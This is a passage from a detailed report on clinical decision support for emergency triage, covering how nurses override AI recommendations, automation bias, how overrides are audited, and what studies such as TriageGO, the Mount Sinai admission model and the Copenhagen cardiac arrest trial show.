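There is a fairly strong case for having the nurse choose a triage level before seeing the system's recommendation. She has to choose one anyway, so this adds only a few seconds, and the log then shows what she would have done without the system. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with AI, used such first answers to distinguish "good switches" (from a wrong answer to a right one) from "bad switches" (from right to wrong). Without a first answer, a bad switch looks like ordinary agreement. Patients who obviously need immediate lifesaving treatment should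 bypass this step.

The software must calculate its recommendation without seeing the triage level the nurse assigned. Everett and colleagues compared the physician's three initial diagnoses with those GPT-4 proposed in 58 cases. GPT-4's list included all three in 3% of cases when it worked first, and in 48% when it had been given the physician's answer and told to disregard it. A nurse may mistake such agreement for independent confirmation when the model has partly copied her answer.

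A hospital can test both orders in a simulation before it chooses one. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes a usable design from time-critical care. Each of 35 clinicians received nine correct and three incorrect recommendations, enough errors to measure over-reliance without destroying trust in the system. The researchers put the errors in borderline decisions so they would look plausible. They also tested a display that summarised the patient's information without recommending anything, which is another option for a triage screen.

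### Downgrades, reasons and silence

An unjustified downgrade can leave a sick patient in the waiting room, whereas an unjustified upgrade mainly makes other patients wait longer. This difference in harm is the argument for letting a nurse upgrade alone but having a second nurse check downgrades. No trial has compared this rule with its alternatives in triage.

A second check should apply whenever the final level is less urgent than either the nurse's first choice or the recommendation, and the patient should keep the more urgent level until someone completes the check. Checking only overrides would miss some of these cases. If a nurse first chooses level 2 and then accepts a recommendation of level 3, the patient loses priority without an override.

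The checking workload depends on how often nurses disagree with the system. If nurses in a department with 60,000 visits a year override 13.5% of recommendations, and half of those overrides are downgrades, there will be about 11 checks a day. At two minutes each, they would take 22 minutes of a colleague's time, not counting checks on accepted downgrades. A department that cannot spare this time could check only moves from level 2 to level 3. It should also watch for nurses who stop downgrading because the check is a nuisance, which would increase over-triage.

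Recording reasons takes time from a short encounter. Triage nurses have three to five minutes per patient, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, a study from China. In that time, a nurse could realistically tap a reason from a short list: the patient's appearance, information the system lacks, a wrong input, a doctor's instruction, crowding, or other. The list includes crowding because the hospital needs to know when it causes downgrades. The new level must take effect before the nurse gives any reason, and she can add a sentence later.

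If staff must give a reason only when they override the software, agreeing is the quickest way to finish, so the form encourages automation bias. The software can reduce this by also asking for a reason after a random sample of acceptances.

Some recommendations get no response. Half of the participants in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment had 45 seconds per case, and they left 50 of 714 decisions blank. The researchers counted the blanks as rejections, which raised that group's rejection rate for correct recommendations from 10.8% to 17.6%. A triage log should record "no response" separately, because counting blanks as agreement would distort the figures just as badly in the other direction.

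The patient also needs a triage level in the meantime. A safe default is the more urgent of the nurse's provisional level and the recommendation, with an alert to the nurse in charge after a fixed time. The software should never apply a less urgent level because a timer has run out.

When the system fails, the screen should show clearly that there is no recommendation. Staff could mistake a blank space for reassurance and make an omission error. Partial failures are harder to notice. Everett and colleagues' system failed to display the intended comparison of the two opinions in 10% of the cases in which physicians answered first. Nurses who routinely choose a triage level first can keep working through a failure because their level is already in the record. Those who normally start from the recommendation need regular practice without it.

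### What makes an override real

EU law requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override it, but an override button alone does not guarantee that a nurse can do so. She needs enough time to disagree, so changing a triage level should take no more steps than accepting one. She also needs the authority to change the level without a doctor's permission.

The triage nurse needs information she can check quickly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* presents an experiment with 101 radiologists in which step-by-step reasoning was the explanation format that improved accuracy most. A list of possible diagnoses raised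 the risk of following wrong advice, according to the trade report *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, so offering several options does not necessarily make a clinician more independent. For triage, the inputs that drove the recommendation are probably the most useful thing to show, because the nurse can compare them with the patient in front of her.

General training in AI is not enough to protect physicians from an AI's errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course could consult ChatGPT on six cases. Those given suggestions with deliberate errors did significantly worse than those given error-free ones. Warnings at the moment of decision may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues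 (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three different LLMs. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial, so far reported only in a preprint, tested the two cues together, so either could be responsible. The traffic light can also be green when all three models make the same error.

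Finally, managers must not penalize nurses for disagreeing with the model. If they question a nurse whenever she overrides a recommendation and the patient does badly, but never when she follows a wrong one, she will learn to agree. Reviews should treat both cases alike. Setting a target for the override rate has a similar effect, and the rate is a poor measure anyway.

### Two groups with the same override rate

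Suppose a system assesses 1,000 invented patients and recommends the right triage level for 850. Two groups of nurses see the same patients and recommendations. Whenever they override a wrong recommendation, they choose the right level.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 790 | 740 |
| Right recommendations overridden (harmful overrides) | 60 | 110 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden (helpful overrides) | 75 | 25 |
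| Wrong recommendations accepted (errors accepted) | 75 | 125 |
| Override rate | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Patients with the right final level | 865 | 765 |

Both groups override 135 recommendations, but Group A ends with 100 more patients at the right level. The net effect of the overrides accounts for the difference:

net effect = helpful overrides − harmful overrides

The net effect is 75 − 60 = +15 for Group A and 25 − 110 = −85 for Group B. Adding these to the system's 850 gives final totals of 865 for Group A and 765 for Group B.

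Group A caught 75 of the system's 150 errors (50%), while Group B caught 17%. Group A wrongly overrode 60 of the 850 correct recommendations (7%), while Group B wrongly overrode 13%. At a hospital with Group B's figures, nurses are overriding at the wrong moments, and urging them to override more or less often would not help.

Some real overrides replace one wrong triage level with another, as when a nurse changes a level 4 to level 3 for a patient who belongs at level 2. If 20 of Group A's 75 helpful overrides had done this, the net effect would be 55 − 60 = −5. Even the original +15 is weak evidence of a benefit, because if helpful and harmful overrides were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 75 to 60 would arise by chance about one time in five.

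The net effect compares the nurses with the system working alone, so it does not measure whether the system helped them. If Group A's nurses would have been right about 880 patients unaided, the system made their decisions worse, even though they improved on its performance. Evaluators can only detect this if they have the nurses' answers from before they saw the system's, or a comparison group without the system.

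Nobody in a live department knows the correct triage level for all 1,000 patients, so reviewers must work from samples. Reviewing only the overrides would miss the errors that nurses accepted. In a random sample of 200 accepted recommendations, reviewers would expect to find about 17 errors for Group A and 29 for Group B. They should judge each case without knowing which level came from the nurse and which from the software.

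### Which errors, and by whose standard

The table weights all errors equally. Suppose that 30 of the system's 150 errors were dangerous, placing urgent patients at level 3 or below, and the other 120 were minor, placing patients too high. Suppose also that Group A corrected 5 dangerous errors and 70 minor ones, while its harmful overrides created 20 dangerous errors and 40 minor ones. Group B's 25 corrections all fixed dangerous errors, and its 110 harmful overrides all created minor ones. The last row below gives 5 points to each urgent patient placed too low and 1 point to each patient placed too high.

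| | System alone | With Group A | With Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients placed too low | 30 | 45 | 5 |
| Patients placed too high | 120 | 90 | 230 |
| All errors | 150 | 135 | 235 |
| Weighted points | 270 | 315 | 255 |

Group B now has the best total and Group A the worst. Any weight above 3.5 for a dangerous error puts Group B ahead of Group A, so the hospital has to choose the weight before it sees the results. A weight of 1 for over-triage may also be too low in a crowded department, where 110 unnecessary upgrades would delay people who are really ill. Any report of a weighted total should also give the number of urgent patients placed in too low a category.

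The choice of reference standard can just as easily change whether an override counts as helpful or harmful. When the nurse moved the man with diabetes from the recommended level 2 to level 3, her override was helpful judged by whether he died or went to intensive care, but harmful judged by expert consensus. If the standard is the level the nurse finally recorded, every override is correct by definition.

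Suppose a second expert panel reviews Group B's 110 harmful overrides and decides the nurses were right about 60 of them. The system's score falls from 850 to 790. Group B now has 85 helpful overrides and 50 harmful ones, so its net effect changes from −85 to +35, although the nurses' decisions are the same.

*Triage Accuracy and the Safety of User-Initiated Symptom Assessment* reports that the symptom checker Omaolo differed from the nurse's assessment in 406 of 877 cases, but the researchers classed only 21 assessments as unsafe. According to the review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, they examined 21 critical assessments individually and found that patient safety had not been compromised. If a nurse had changed all 406 assessments to her own level, all 406 overrides would count as helpful when judged by exact match, at most 21 when judged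 by safety, and perhaps none when judged by actual harm.

### Referring uncertain cases to a person

Nurses cannot examine every recommendation with equal care, so a system could direct their attention to the cases where it is most likely to be wrong. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with an LLM agent that can run on a hospital's own computers. The agent questioned a simulated patient, requested test results and named a diagnosis. It went through each of 551 cases five times, and the researchers scored how similar its five diagnoses were in meaning. Cases that scored at least 0.90 stayed with the agent, and the rest went to a clinician.

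| | Agent right | Agent wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the agent | 269 | 3 | 272 |
| Referred to a clinician | 230 | 49 | 279 |

The agent kept 49.4% of the cases and was right about 98.9% of them, compared with 90.6% of all cases. Of its 52 errors, 49 were in the cases it referred. Consistency also worked better than the probability the model assigned to its own answer. At the strictest probability threshold the researchers tested, the agent kept only 22.5% of cases and was right about 97.6% of them. When they withheld the patient's initial history and let the simulated patient give unreliable answers, accuracy fell to 70.2% and consistency fell sharply, but the model's probabilities changed much less.

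However, the task was diagnosis, and every patient had one of seven conditions, whereas a triage system has to judge the urgency of anyone who walks in. On a harder set of published case reports, the best result was 89.9% accuracy on the 32.0% of cases the agent kept. The threshold also does not transfer between systems. At a threshold of 0.85, changing only the software that compared the diagnoses raised the share of cases kept from 62.6% to 73.9%.

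Repeated runs used about five times as much computing as one run. At the 0.90 threshold, seven errors remained with three runs per case and one with ten, though the agent also kept fewer cases with ten. A fixed risk model cannot use this method because it gives the same answer every time, but it can refer patients whose scores lie close to the operating threshold.

Some errors are both confident and consistent. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the remaining errors came from disputed reference diagnoses, but in others the agent had chosen a familiar illness and overlooked the decisive evidence. In the telephone triage experiment by Janiszewski and colleagues, the LLM without a guideline gave the same answer on all ten runs in 40 of 50 scenarios, but 12 of those 40 answers were wrong. A filter that kept only unanimous answers would have been right 70% of the time, only slightly better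 than the model's overall average of 65.8%.

A hospital that adopts referral by confidence therefore still needs a nurse to assess the patients the system labels as clear cases. It should also measure whether the nurse examines these patients less carefully, since a label such as "high confidence" may strengthen automation bias in just the cases where an error is hardest to notice. The hospital should check results for older patients separately, because Zhang and colleagues' agent was less accurate for them and a single threshold may protect them less well than younger adults.

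## What happened when clinicians worked with triage systems

Most of the evidence on overrides comes from clinicians reading written cases. A few studies have followed nurses and dispatchers at work, but only those that showed staff the system's output and let them reject it can provide evidence on overrides. The others only compared the system's predictions with the staff's own.

### TriageGO in three emergency departments

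*Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2025) is the main study of a triage system in daily use. Three emergency departments of Yale New Haven Health, a hospital group in the northeastern United States, introduced TriageGO at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. The researchers compared the 180 days before and after the introduction in each department, a total of 174,648 visits.

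TriageGO, the risk model described at the start, turns a patient's chances of critical care, emergency surgery and admission into a recommended triage level. Each department had its own version of the algorithm. According to the press article *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), nurses saw the recommended level and the reasons for it, marked whether they agreed, and then assigned a level themselves.

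The triage levels changed considerably. The counts below come from *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, the economic evaluation of the same three departments, except for those in the top row. That row is the total minus the other two rows.

| Triage level | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| 4–5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
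| All visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |

The number of patients at levels 1 and 2 hardly changed, but their share fell because the departments saw more people. The main change was a large shift from level 3 to levels 4 and 5. Many hospitals send level 4 and 5 patients to a fast track, a separate area where staff treat minor problems quickly, often without using a bed.

Nurses also recognised more of the sickest patients. Of the patients who later died in hospital or went to intensive care, they gave an urgent level to 78.8% before TriageGO and 83.1% afterwards. They did this while placing a smaller share of all arrivals at levels 1 and 2 than before, so the increase did not come from calling more people urgent. Unless the patients had changed, the nurses had become better at identifying urgent cases.

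About one in six critically ill patients still received too low a level. A buyer should ask how many of these patients were assigned to levels 4 and 5, because the tool mainly increased the number of patients at those levels. Chest pain became more common among low-acuity patients. Most chest pain is harmless, but missing a heart attack in a fast-track patient is a serious error.

Taylor and colleagues found no change in the recognition of patients who needed emergency surgery. TriageGO defines emergency surgery as any operation in an operating room within 12 hours of the patient leaving the emergency department's care. That would include many appendicitis cases, which nurses can reasonably place at level 3, so assignment to level 1 or 2 may be the wrong measure of recognition for this group.

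The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes. After adjusting for other differences between the two periods, the researchers attributed 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool. The press article gives much larger reductions, but for the groups that changed most: more than two hours in the time before high-acuity patients moved to critical care, and up to 82 minutes in the time to discharge. The share of patients who left before staff had decided whether to admit them barely changed, from 2.3% to 2.2% (calculated from the visit counts in the economic evaluation).

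The study followed patients only until they left the emergency department, so it cannot show whether the extra patients nurses recognised lived longer or recovered better.

### What else changed between the two periods

In a before-and-after comparison, anything else that changed when the tool arrived can look like an effect of the tool. The most obvious problem here is season. If the 180-day periods fell immediately before and after the start date, the comparison was between a winter and a summer for a department that began in May 2021 or April 2023. Hospitals are usually fuller in winter, when respiratory infections are common, and the time before a transfer to intensive care depends heavily on whether a bed is free there. Patients would therefore probably have moved through faster in the later period even without the tool.

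The pandemic further complicates the comparison. Many people stayed away from emergency departments in the winter of 2020–21 and returned later, which could explain part of the 9.6% rise in visits. The pandemic may also have changed the mix of critically ill patients. Separately, any new system brings training and attention from managers, and nurses may triage more carefully when they know they are being studied.

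Two features of the study make a real effect more plausible. The departments started at different times, so no single event can explain a change that appeared in all three. Stays also became shorter even though visits increased, which would normally lengthen them.

The evidence is strongest for the change in triage levels. Seasonal variation does not usually shift 11.5% of all patients from the upper levels to levels 4 and 5, and the shift began when the software started recommending those levels. The rise in sensitivity for critical illness is less certain, because a modest change in the mix of patients could produce a difference of 4.3 percentage points, and the shorter stays are the least certain result. A stronger design would have compared each department with departments that had not yet started using the software, over the same months.

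### Nurses who agreed and nurses who did not

Taylor and colleagues also grouped the nurses by how often they agreed with TriageGO. Nurses with high agreement generally did better than the tool would have done alone, while those with low agreement did worse than the tool on every measure.

Nurses who triage more accurately would tend to agree with the tool more often even if they had never looked at the screen, so this pattern does not show that agreeing with the tool improves a nurse's triage. Suppose, using invented figures, that a tool correctly judges whether a patient is urgent 80% of the time, while Nurse X is right 90% of the time without help and Nurse Y 65% of the time. If the nurses' mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, X will agree with the tool on about 74% of patients (72% because both are right and 2% because both are wrong), and Y on about 59% (52% and 7%).

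The researchers acknowledge this explanation. *What if AI ran ER triage?* quotes them as writing that nurses in the high-agreement group may have "possessed greater clinical acumen independent of the CDS" (the decision-support tool). If so, they would have known when to follow the tool because they were better nurses.

Differences between patients could also contribute. A nurse who mostly works nights may see more intoxicated or confused people, whose urgency is hard to judge, and so may disagree with the tool more often and make more errors. Comparing her with the tool on the same patients only partly solves this problem, because a patient can be hard for a nurse to assess but easy for a model.

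Copying, however, cannot explain the result, because a nurse who accepted every recommendation would be exactly as accurate as the tool. To be more accurate than the tool, the high-agreement nurses must have made more helpful overrides than harmful ones. The low-agreement nurses' overrides reduced accuracy overall. This is the best evidence from live departments that overrides can improve accuracy, though they do not always do so.

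Even that depends on the reference standard. A standard based on death or intensive care leaves out dangers such as the low blood sugar of the man with diabetes, so some overrides by the low-agreement nurses may have been justified even though they counted as mistakes.

A hospital could test the skill explanation with records it already has. If the high-agreement nurses were already better at triage in the six months before the hospital introduced the tool, skill accounts for at least part of the gap. To measure the tool's effect, the hospital could withhold the recommendation for a random sample of patients and compare each nurse's decisions with and without it. Until someone has done this, a manager should not use agreement rates to judge nurses. Requiring everyone to follow the tool would bring the low-agreement group up to the tool's level, but it would also worsen the decisions of nurses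 who triage better than it does.

### Who paid and who profits

The people who produced this evidence have close ties to the manufacturer. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the tool, and the university licensed it to Radiometer, a subsidiary of the Danaher Corporation. Scott Levin and Jeremiah Hinson, who co-wrote the economic evaluation, work for another Danaher subsidiary and are entitled to royalties. Hinson is also an author of the NEJM AI study. Taylor reports research funding from Beckman Coulter, which Danaher also owns. *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the same kind of deployment, lists Beckman Coulter Diagnostics among its authors' affiliations.

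Danaher funded the economic evaluation, whose results can depend heavily on whether the tool caused the increase in visits. Hospital revenue rose by $15.4 million between the two periods. About $13 million of that corresponds to the 7,795 additional visits, which the evaluation treats as capacity created by the tool. If most hospital costs are fixed, as hospital managers tend to assume, the departments kept $12.6 million of the increase. If each visit costs the same amount to provide, they kept $0.9 million. For a crowded department that becomes 5% more efficient, the highest price worth paying for the tool is $66.02 per visit if most costs are fixed and $4.69 if each visit costs the same. If demand is stable and no extra patients come, the highest price is $8.00 per visit even on the managers' assumption.

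All these sums are too high if the extra patients would have come anyway, and the evaluation acknowledges that unmeasured differences between the periods would affect its estimates. Researchers with a commercial stake in the product chose which periods to compare and which differences to adjust for. That does not make the visit counts wrong, but an independent team would need the patient-level data, which are not public, to check whether the results hold under other reasonable choices.

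### Nurses and a model at Mount Sinai

In September and October 2024, 574 triage nurses in six emergency departments at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, recorded whether they expected each adult patient to be admitted. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compares their predictions for 46,912 of these visits with those of a model trained on earlier visits. Neither the nurses nor the model received the other's predictions at the bedside.

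| | Accuracy | Share of admitted patients found | Share of predicted admissions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 81.6% | 64.8% | 52.2% |
| Model, threshold 0.30 | 85.4% | 70.8% | 60.6% |
| Model, threshold 0.50 | 86.7% | 45.3% | 77.1% |
| Model at 0.50 combined with nurses | 86.2% | Not reported | Not reported |

Accuracy is a poor guide here because only 19.4% of the patients were admitted. Predicting that everyone would go home would have been right 80.6% of the time, almost as often as the nurses were. The fairest comparison is with the model at a threshold of 0.30, where it predicted slightly fewer admissions than the nurses. It was better at this task, though not by a wide margin, identifying 6,455 of the 9,123 admitted patients, against about 5,900 for the nurses, with fewer false alarms.

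Adding the nurses' predictions to the model did not improve it. Mount Sinai's own announcement, *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care*, presents this as a surprise and as a sign that the model predicts well by itself. There are three reasons not to read this result as evidence that nurses have nothing to add.

The model's inputs included the ESI level the nurse had assigned, which was among the strongest single predictors, and the text of her triage note. The study therefore tested whether adding her yes-or-no prediction of admission improved a model that already drew on her assessment.

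The method of combining the predictions was also crude. Nover and colleagues counted the model's prediction and the nurse's as votes and predicted admission if more than half of the votes favoured it. With one vote each, both would have to predict admission. At a threshold of 0.50, the model alone missed more than half of the admitted patients. Requiring the nurse to agree as well could not recover any of those patients and could miss others.

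Finally, a yes-or-no prediction does not show how confident the nurse was. Nover and colleagues cite earlier research in which a simple score predicted admission better than nurses did overall, but nurses did better when they were confident. A system that gave more weight to confident nurses might have benefited from their predictions.

The nurses did not see the model's prediction, so none of this is direct evidence about overrides. The prediction did not affect any patient's care, and Mount Sinai describes live use as the next phase.

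### Why admission is not urgency

In the Mount Sinai records, too, admission and urgency are only loosely connected. The table covers visits from January 2019 to October 2024 with a recorded ESI level, and the last column is calculated from the study's counts.

| ESI level | Patients | Admitted | Share of all admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,088 | 64.8% | 3% |
| 2 | 363,734 | 38.6% | 45% |
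| 3 | 985,946 | 16.0% | 50% |
| 4 | 367,072 | 1.9% | 2% |
| 5 | 47,136 | 0.5% | Less than 1% |

Half of all admitted patients had been assigned level 3, while more than a third of level 1 patients were never admitted. Some of them may have died in the department, but others will have recovered after rapid treatment, like the man with diabetes.

Patients who need admission but can safely wait are just as common as urgent patients who don't need admission. An elderly woman with a broken wrist may need a bed because she lives alone and cannot dress herself, but she can safely wait two hours for it. Urgency depends on how much harm a delay would do, whereas admission also depends on the patient's home, the hospital's policies and the beds available.

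The two tasks also call for different operating thresholds. A bed planner wants few false alarms, because each one holds a bed for someone who goes home while another patient waits. At a threshold of 0.30, four in ten of the model's predicted admissions were wrong. A triage nurse mainly wants to avoid missing anyone in danger. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 would catch 94.3% of admissions, but only about a third of flagged patients would need a bed.

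This matters for TriageGO because it uses the probability of admission to choose among levels 3, 4 and 5. The patients who moved into levels 4 and 5 at Yale were therefore those with a low predicted probability of admission. That is a reasonable guide to who can wait, but it could give too low a priority to a patient who needs prompt treatment and can then go home.

### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

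The earliest large trial of this kind took place in an emergency call centre in Copenhagen. When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher has to recognise it from a bystander's description and talk the caller through chest compressions. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested whether a model that analysed the calls could help dispatchers recognise cardiac arrests.

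The system turned the caller's speech into text, and a second program used the text to classify whether the call was about a cardiac arrest. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the system gave dispatchers no reasons for its alerts. A dispatcher who doubted an alert could check it only against what the caller said.

On its own, the model identified 85.0% of confirmed cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers working without it. It also raised more false alarms, with a specificity of 97.4% compared with 99.6% for the dispatchers. In 100,000 calls about other problems, the model would raise about 2,600 false alarms and the dispatchers about 400.

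The model flagged 5,242 of the 169,049 calls it processed. Each flagged call was randomly assigned either to show the dispatcher an alert or to show none. This is a strong design because the two groups of calls differed only in what appeared on the screen.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged calls | 2,581 | 2,661 |
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |

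The difference of 2.6 percentage points could easily be due to chance, since these counts are compatible with dispatchers doing anywhere from about 2 points worse with the alert to about 7 points better. The review *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice* lists the trial's other outcomes, which were the time dispatchers took to recognise the arrest and how often they guided the caller through resuscitation. Neither improved significantly.

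The model thus outperformed dispatchers but did not clearly improve their performance, partly because there was little room for improvement. The trial included only calls the model had flagged, and dispatchers who saw no alert still recognised nine in ten of those arrests, missing 32 of 336.

The dispatchers may also have had good reason to distrust the alerts, since about seven in eight flagged calls were not cardiac arrests. Someone who has seen a run of false alerts is likely to discount the next one, but the trial does not establish that this happened. Dispatchers recognised all but 22 of the arrests for which they saw an alert. They could have missed those 22 because they distrusted the alerts, because the alerts came too late or because the calls were confusing.

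The trial is now mainly of historical interest as a test of the technology, because speech recognition has improved a great deal since. It is still relevant to evaluation, because a buyer who had looked only at the model's higher sensitivity would have expected a benefit that the randomised comparison did not find.

### Later trials

The Swedish ambulance trial by Spangler and colleagues, described earlier, found a borderline improvement in dispatchers' choices. The system's marking only helped dispatchers choose among patients they already knew were waiting, so a wrong suggestion did not interrupt them as a false alert does.

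The review *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians assessed standardised cases of chest pain. After receiving recommendations from GPT-4, the physicians changed some of their decisions, which became more accurate overall. The trial randomised whether the patient in the case was a White man or a Black woman, but every physician received the advice. The improvement is therefore another before-and-after result, and some of it may have come from thinking about the case a second time.

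Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes a trial of CONCERN, an early-warning system for hospital wards. CONCERN calculates a risk score every hour from how often and when nurses check on a patient, since a worried nurse tends to return more often. The researchers randomised 74 hospital units with more than 60,000 patients. The risk of death was about a third lower on units where staff could see the scores.

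CONCERN and the Mount Sinai model both use nurses' judgement as an input, so neither is evidence for replacing it. The ward result does not apply directly to triage, however, because CONCERN has hours or days of observations for each patient and a triage system has only a few minutes of them. The trial also compared units with and without the scores, so it does not show how often staff disregarded a score or whether they were right to.

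### What nurses in Shanghai reported

Whether nurses override a triage system may depend on what they expect to happen to them if they do. Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, surveyed triage nurses in nine Shanghai emergency departments that were piloting the same system. The system takes vital signs from the hospital's records, analyses the patient's complaint and recommends a level from I to IV, which the nurse can override. Of 196 eligible nurses, 162 returned usable answers, and all had worked with the system for at least three months.

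The survey measured nurses' psychological safety, meaning their belief that they could use, question or override the system, or report a concern about it, without blame. It also covered how well the system suited their work, how understandable its reasons were, how risky it felt, their overall opinion of it and whether they intended to keep using it.

Nurses who felt psychologically safer had a more favourable attitude to the system. The standardised coefficient was 0.40, so a nurse who scored one standard deviation higher on psychological safety tended to score 0.40 of a standard deviation higher on attitude, with the system's fit and explanations held equal. The coefficients were 0.48 for fit with the work and 0.39 for understandable reasons. Attitude in turn predicted intention to use the system, with a coefficient of 0.63. The study's title links psychological safety to intention, but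 the researchers' model connects them only through attitude.

Perceived risk mattered less. Among nurses who saw more risk, a good opinion of the system was slightly less likely to go with an intention to use it. Jiang and colleagues treat this effect with caution because its 95% confidence interval included zero.

Interviews by another team in the same city help explain the result on reasons. In *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, one nurse said she was not unwilling to trust AI but did not know how it reached its judgements. Another assumed that such systems must classify patients by fixed guidelines, regardless of who uses them or when. That assumption is unsafe for any system that includes an LLM, and a nurse who holds it may see no reason to question an odd recommendation.

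The survey has no data on how many recommendations the nurses overrode, whether they were right to, or what happened to the patients. Intention to use a system is also a poor measure of how well a nurse uses it, because a nurse who accepted every recommendation without reading it could give the highest score. Feeling safe might make nurses override more often, use the system more willingly, or both.

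All the answers came from one questionnaire at one time, so the direction of causation is unclear. Nurses who like the system may feel safer questioning it because they rarely need to. The nine departments were early adopters, and the survey left out anyone with less than three months' experience of the system.

Psychological safety varied between individual nurses but not measurably between hospitals. If one department had been much better than the others at protecting nurses who spoke up, the survey should have shown some difference. All nine may have had similar policies, but the data give managers no evidence that a particular hospital's approach made its nurses feel safer.

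A more useful study would combine such a questionnaire with the audit trail. If nurses who felt safe caught more of the system's errors without rejecting more of its correct advice, that would be evidence that psychological safety protects patients.

### What each design can establish

| Study | Did staff see the output? | What the design can establish | What it leaves open about overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
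| TriageGO, before and after | Yes | Whether triage levels and waiting times changed | Whether the tool or something else caused the change, and whether agreement improves triage |
| Mount Sinai, parallel predictions | No | Who predicts admission better | Everything, since nobody could override |
| Copenhagen, randomised alerts | For half of the flagged calls | Whether showing an alert changes recognition | Why dispatchers missed arrests despite an alert |
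| CONCERN, randomised units | On half of the units | Whether the whole system affects deaths | Whether disregarding a score helped or harmed |
| Shanghai, survey | Yes, in their daily work | Which opinions go together | How often nurses override, and with what result |

None of these studies compared patients whose nurse could override the system with patients whose nurse could not. Hospitals are unlikely to run that trial because nurses would have to follow advice they believed to be dangerous. The European Union's rules on high-risk systems would also forbid it once they apply.

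A hospital can instead randomise how overrides work. On some shifts the screen could show the recommendation immediately, and on others only after the nurse has entered a triage level. Or the hospital could require a second nurse to check downgrades on some shifts but not others. Researchers could then use the audit trail to count helpful and harmful overrides under each arrangement, and compare patient outcomes.

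Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of patients suffer serious harm from a delay and that a better override design would reduce this to 0.8%. Researchers would need about 35,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or more if they randomised shifts instead of individual patients. A department with 60,000 visits a year would need well over a year to enrol that many. If nurses override 13.5% of recommendations and the new design affects only those patients, their rate of serious harm would have to fall by about 1.5 percentage points to lower the overall rate by 0.2 points. Several hospitals would probably have to run the trial together, using the same software version and the same rules for recording an override.

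## Introducing the system in stages and monitoring it

A hospital choosing a triage system now cannot wait for a trial of that size. It can limit the harm from a bad choice by introducing the system in stages and deciding beforehand which results would stop the rollout. The criteria below are examples, and each hospital has to set its own figures.

| Stage | What happens | Evidence needed to go on |
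|---|---|---|
| 1. Past data | The hospital runs the system on its own recent visits | Sensitivity and specificity meet the floor at the intended operating threshold; the system passes the consistency, matched-pair and safety-rule tests |
| 2. Silent mode | The system runs on live patients, but the staff treating them do not see its output | Results match stage 1; recommendations arrive in time; few inputs are missing; the log is complete |
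| 3. Limited use | Nurses on some shifts in one department see the recommendations, and reviewers check cases daily | Nurses under-triage fewer urgent patients than without the system, and over-triage stays within its limit |
| 4. Wider use | Other departments join one at a time | Each department passes a short silent run of its own |
| 5. Continued monitoring | The hospital tracks errors, inputs and overrides | Results stay within the limits for as long as the system runs |

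### What published accuracy figures are worth

Most published studies cover only the first stage. In *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, Abdalhalim, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found just six studies that met their criteria, and none reported a test at an outside hospital. They write in the abstract that machine learning reduced mis-triage by 0.3% to 8.9%, but in their results 8.9% is the under-triage rate of a symptom-checking app, not a reduction. The 0.3 comes from *Development and validation of a practical machine-learning triage algorithm*, in which the mis-triage rate was 0.9% with the system and 1.2% with traditional triage, or three fewer errors per 1,000 patients.

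A broader systematic review published in October (Ashour, 2026) included 27 studies. Only four, all of adults in emergency departments, contributed to the pooled AUC for critical care or deterioration, which was 0.874 (95% confidence interval 0.845 to 0.898).

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who becomes critically ill has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1.

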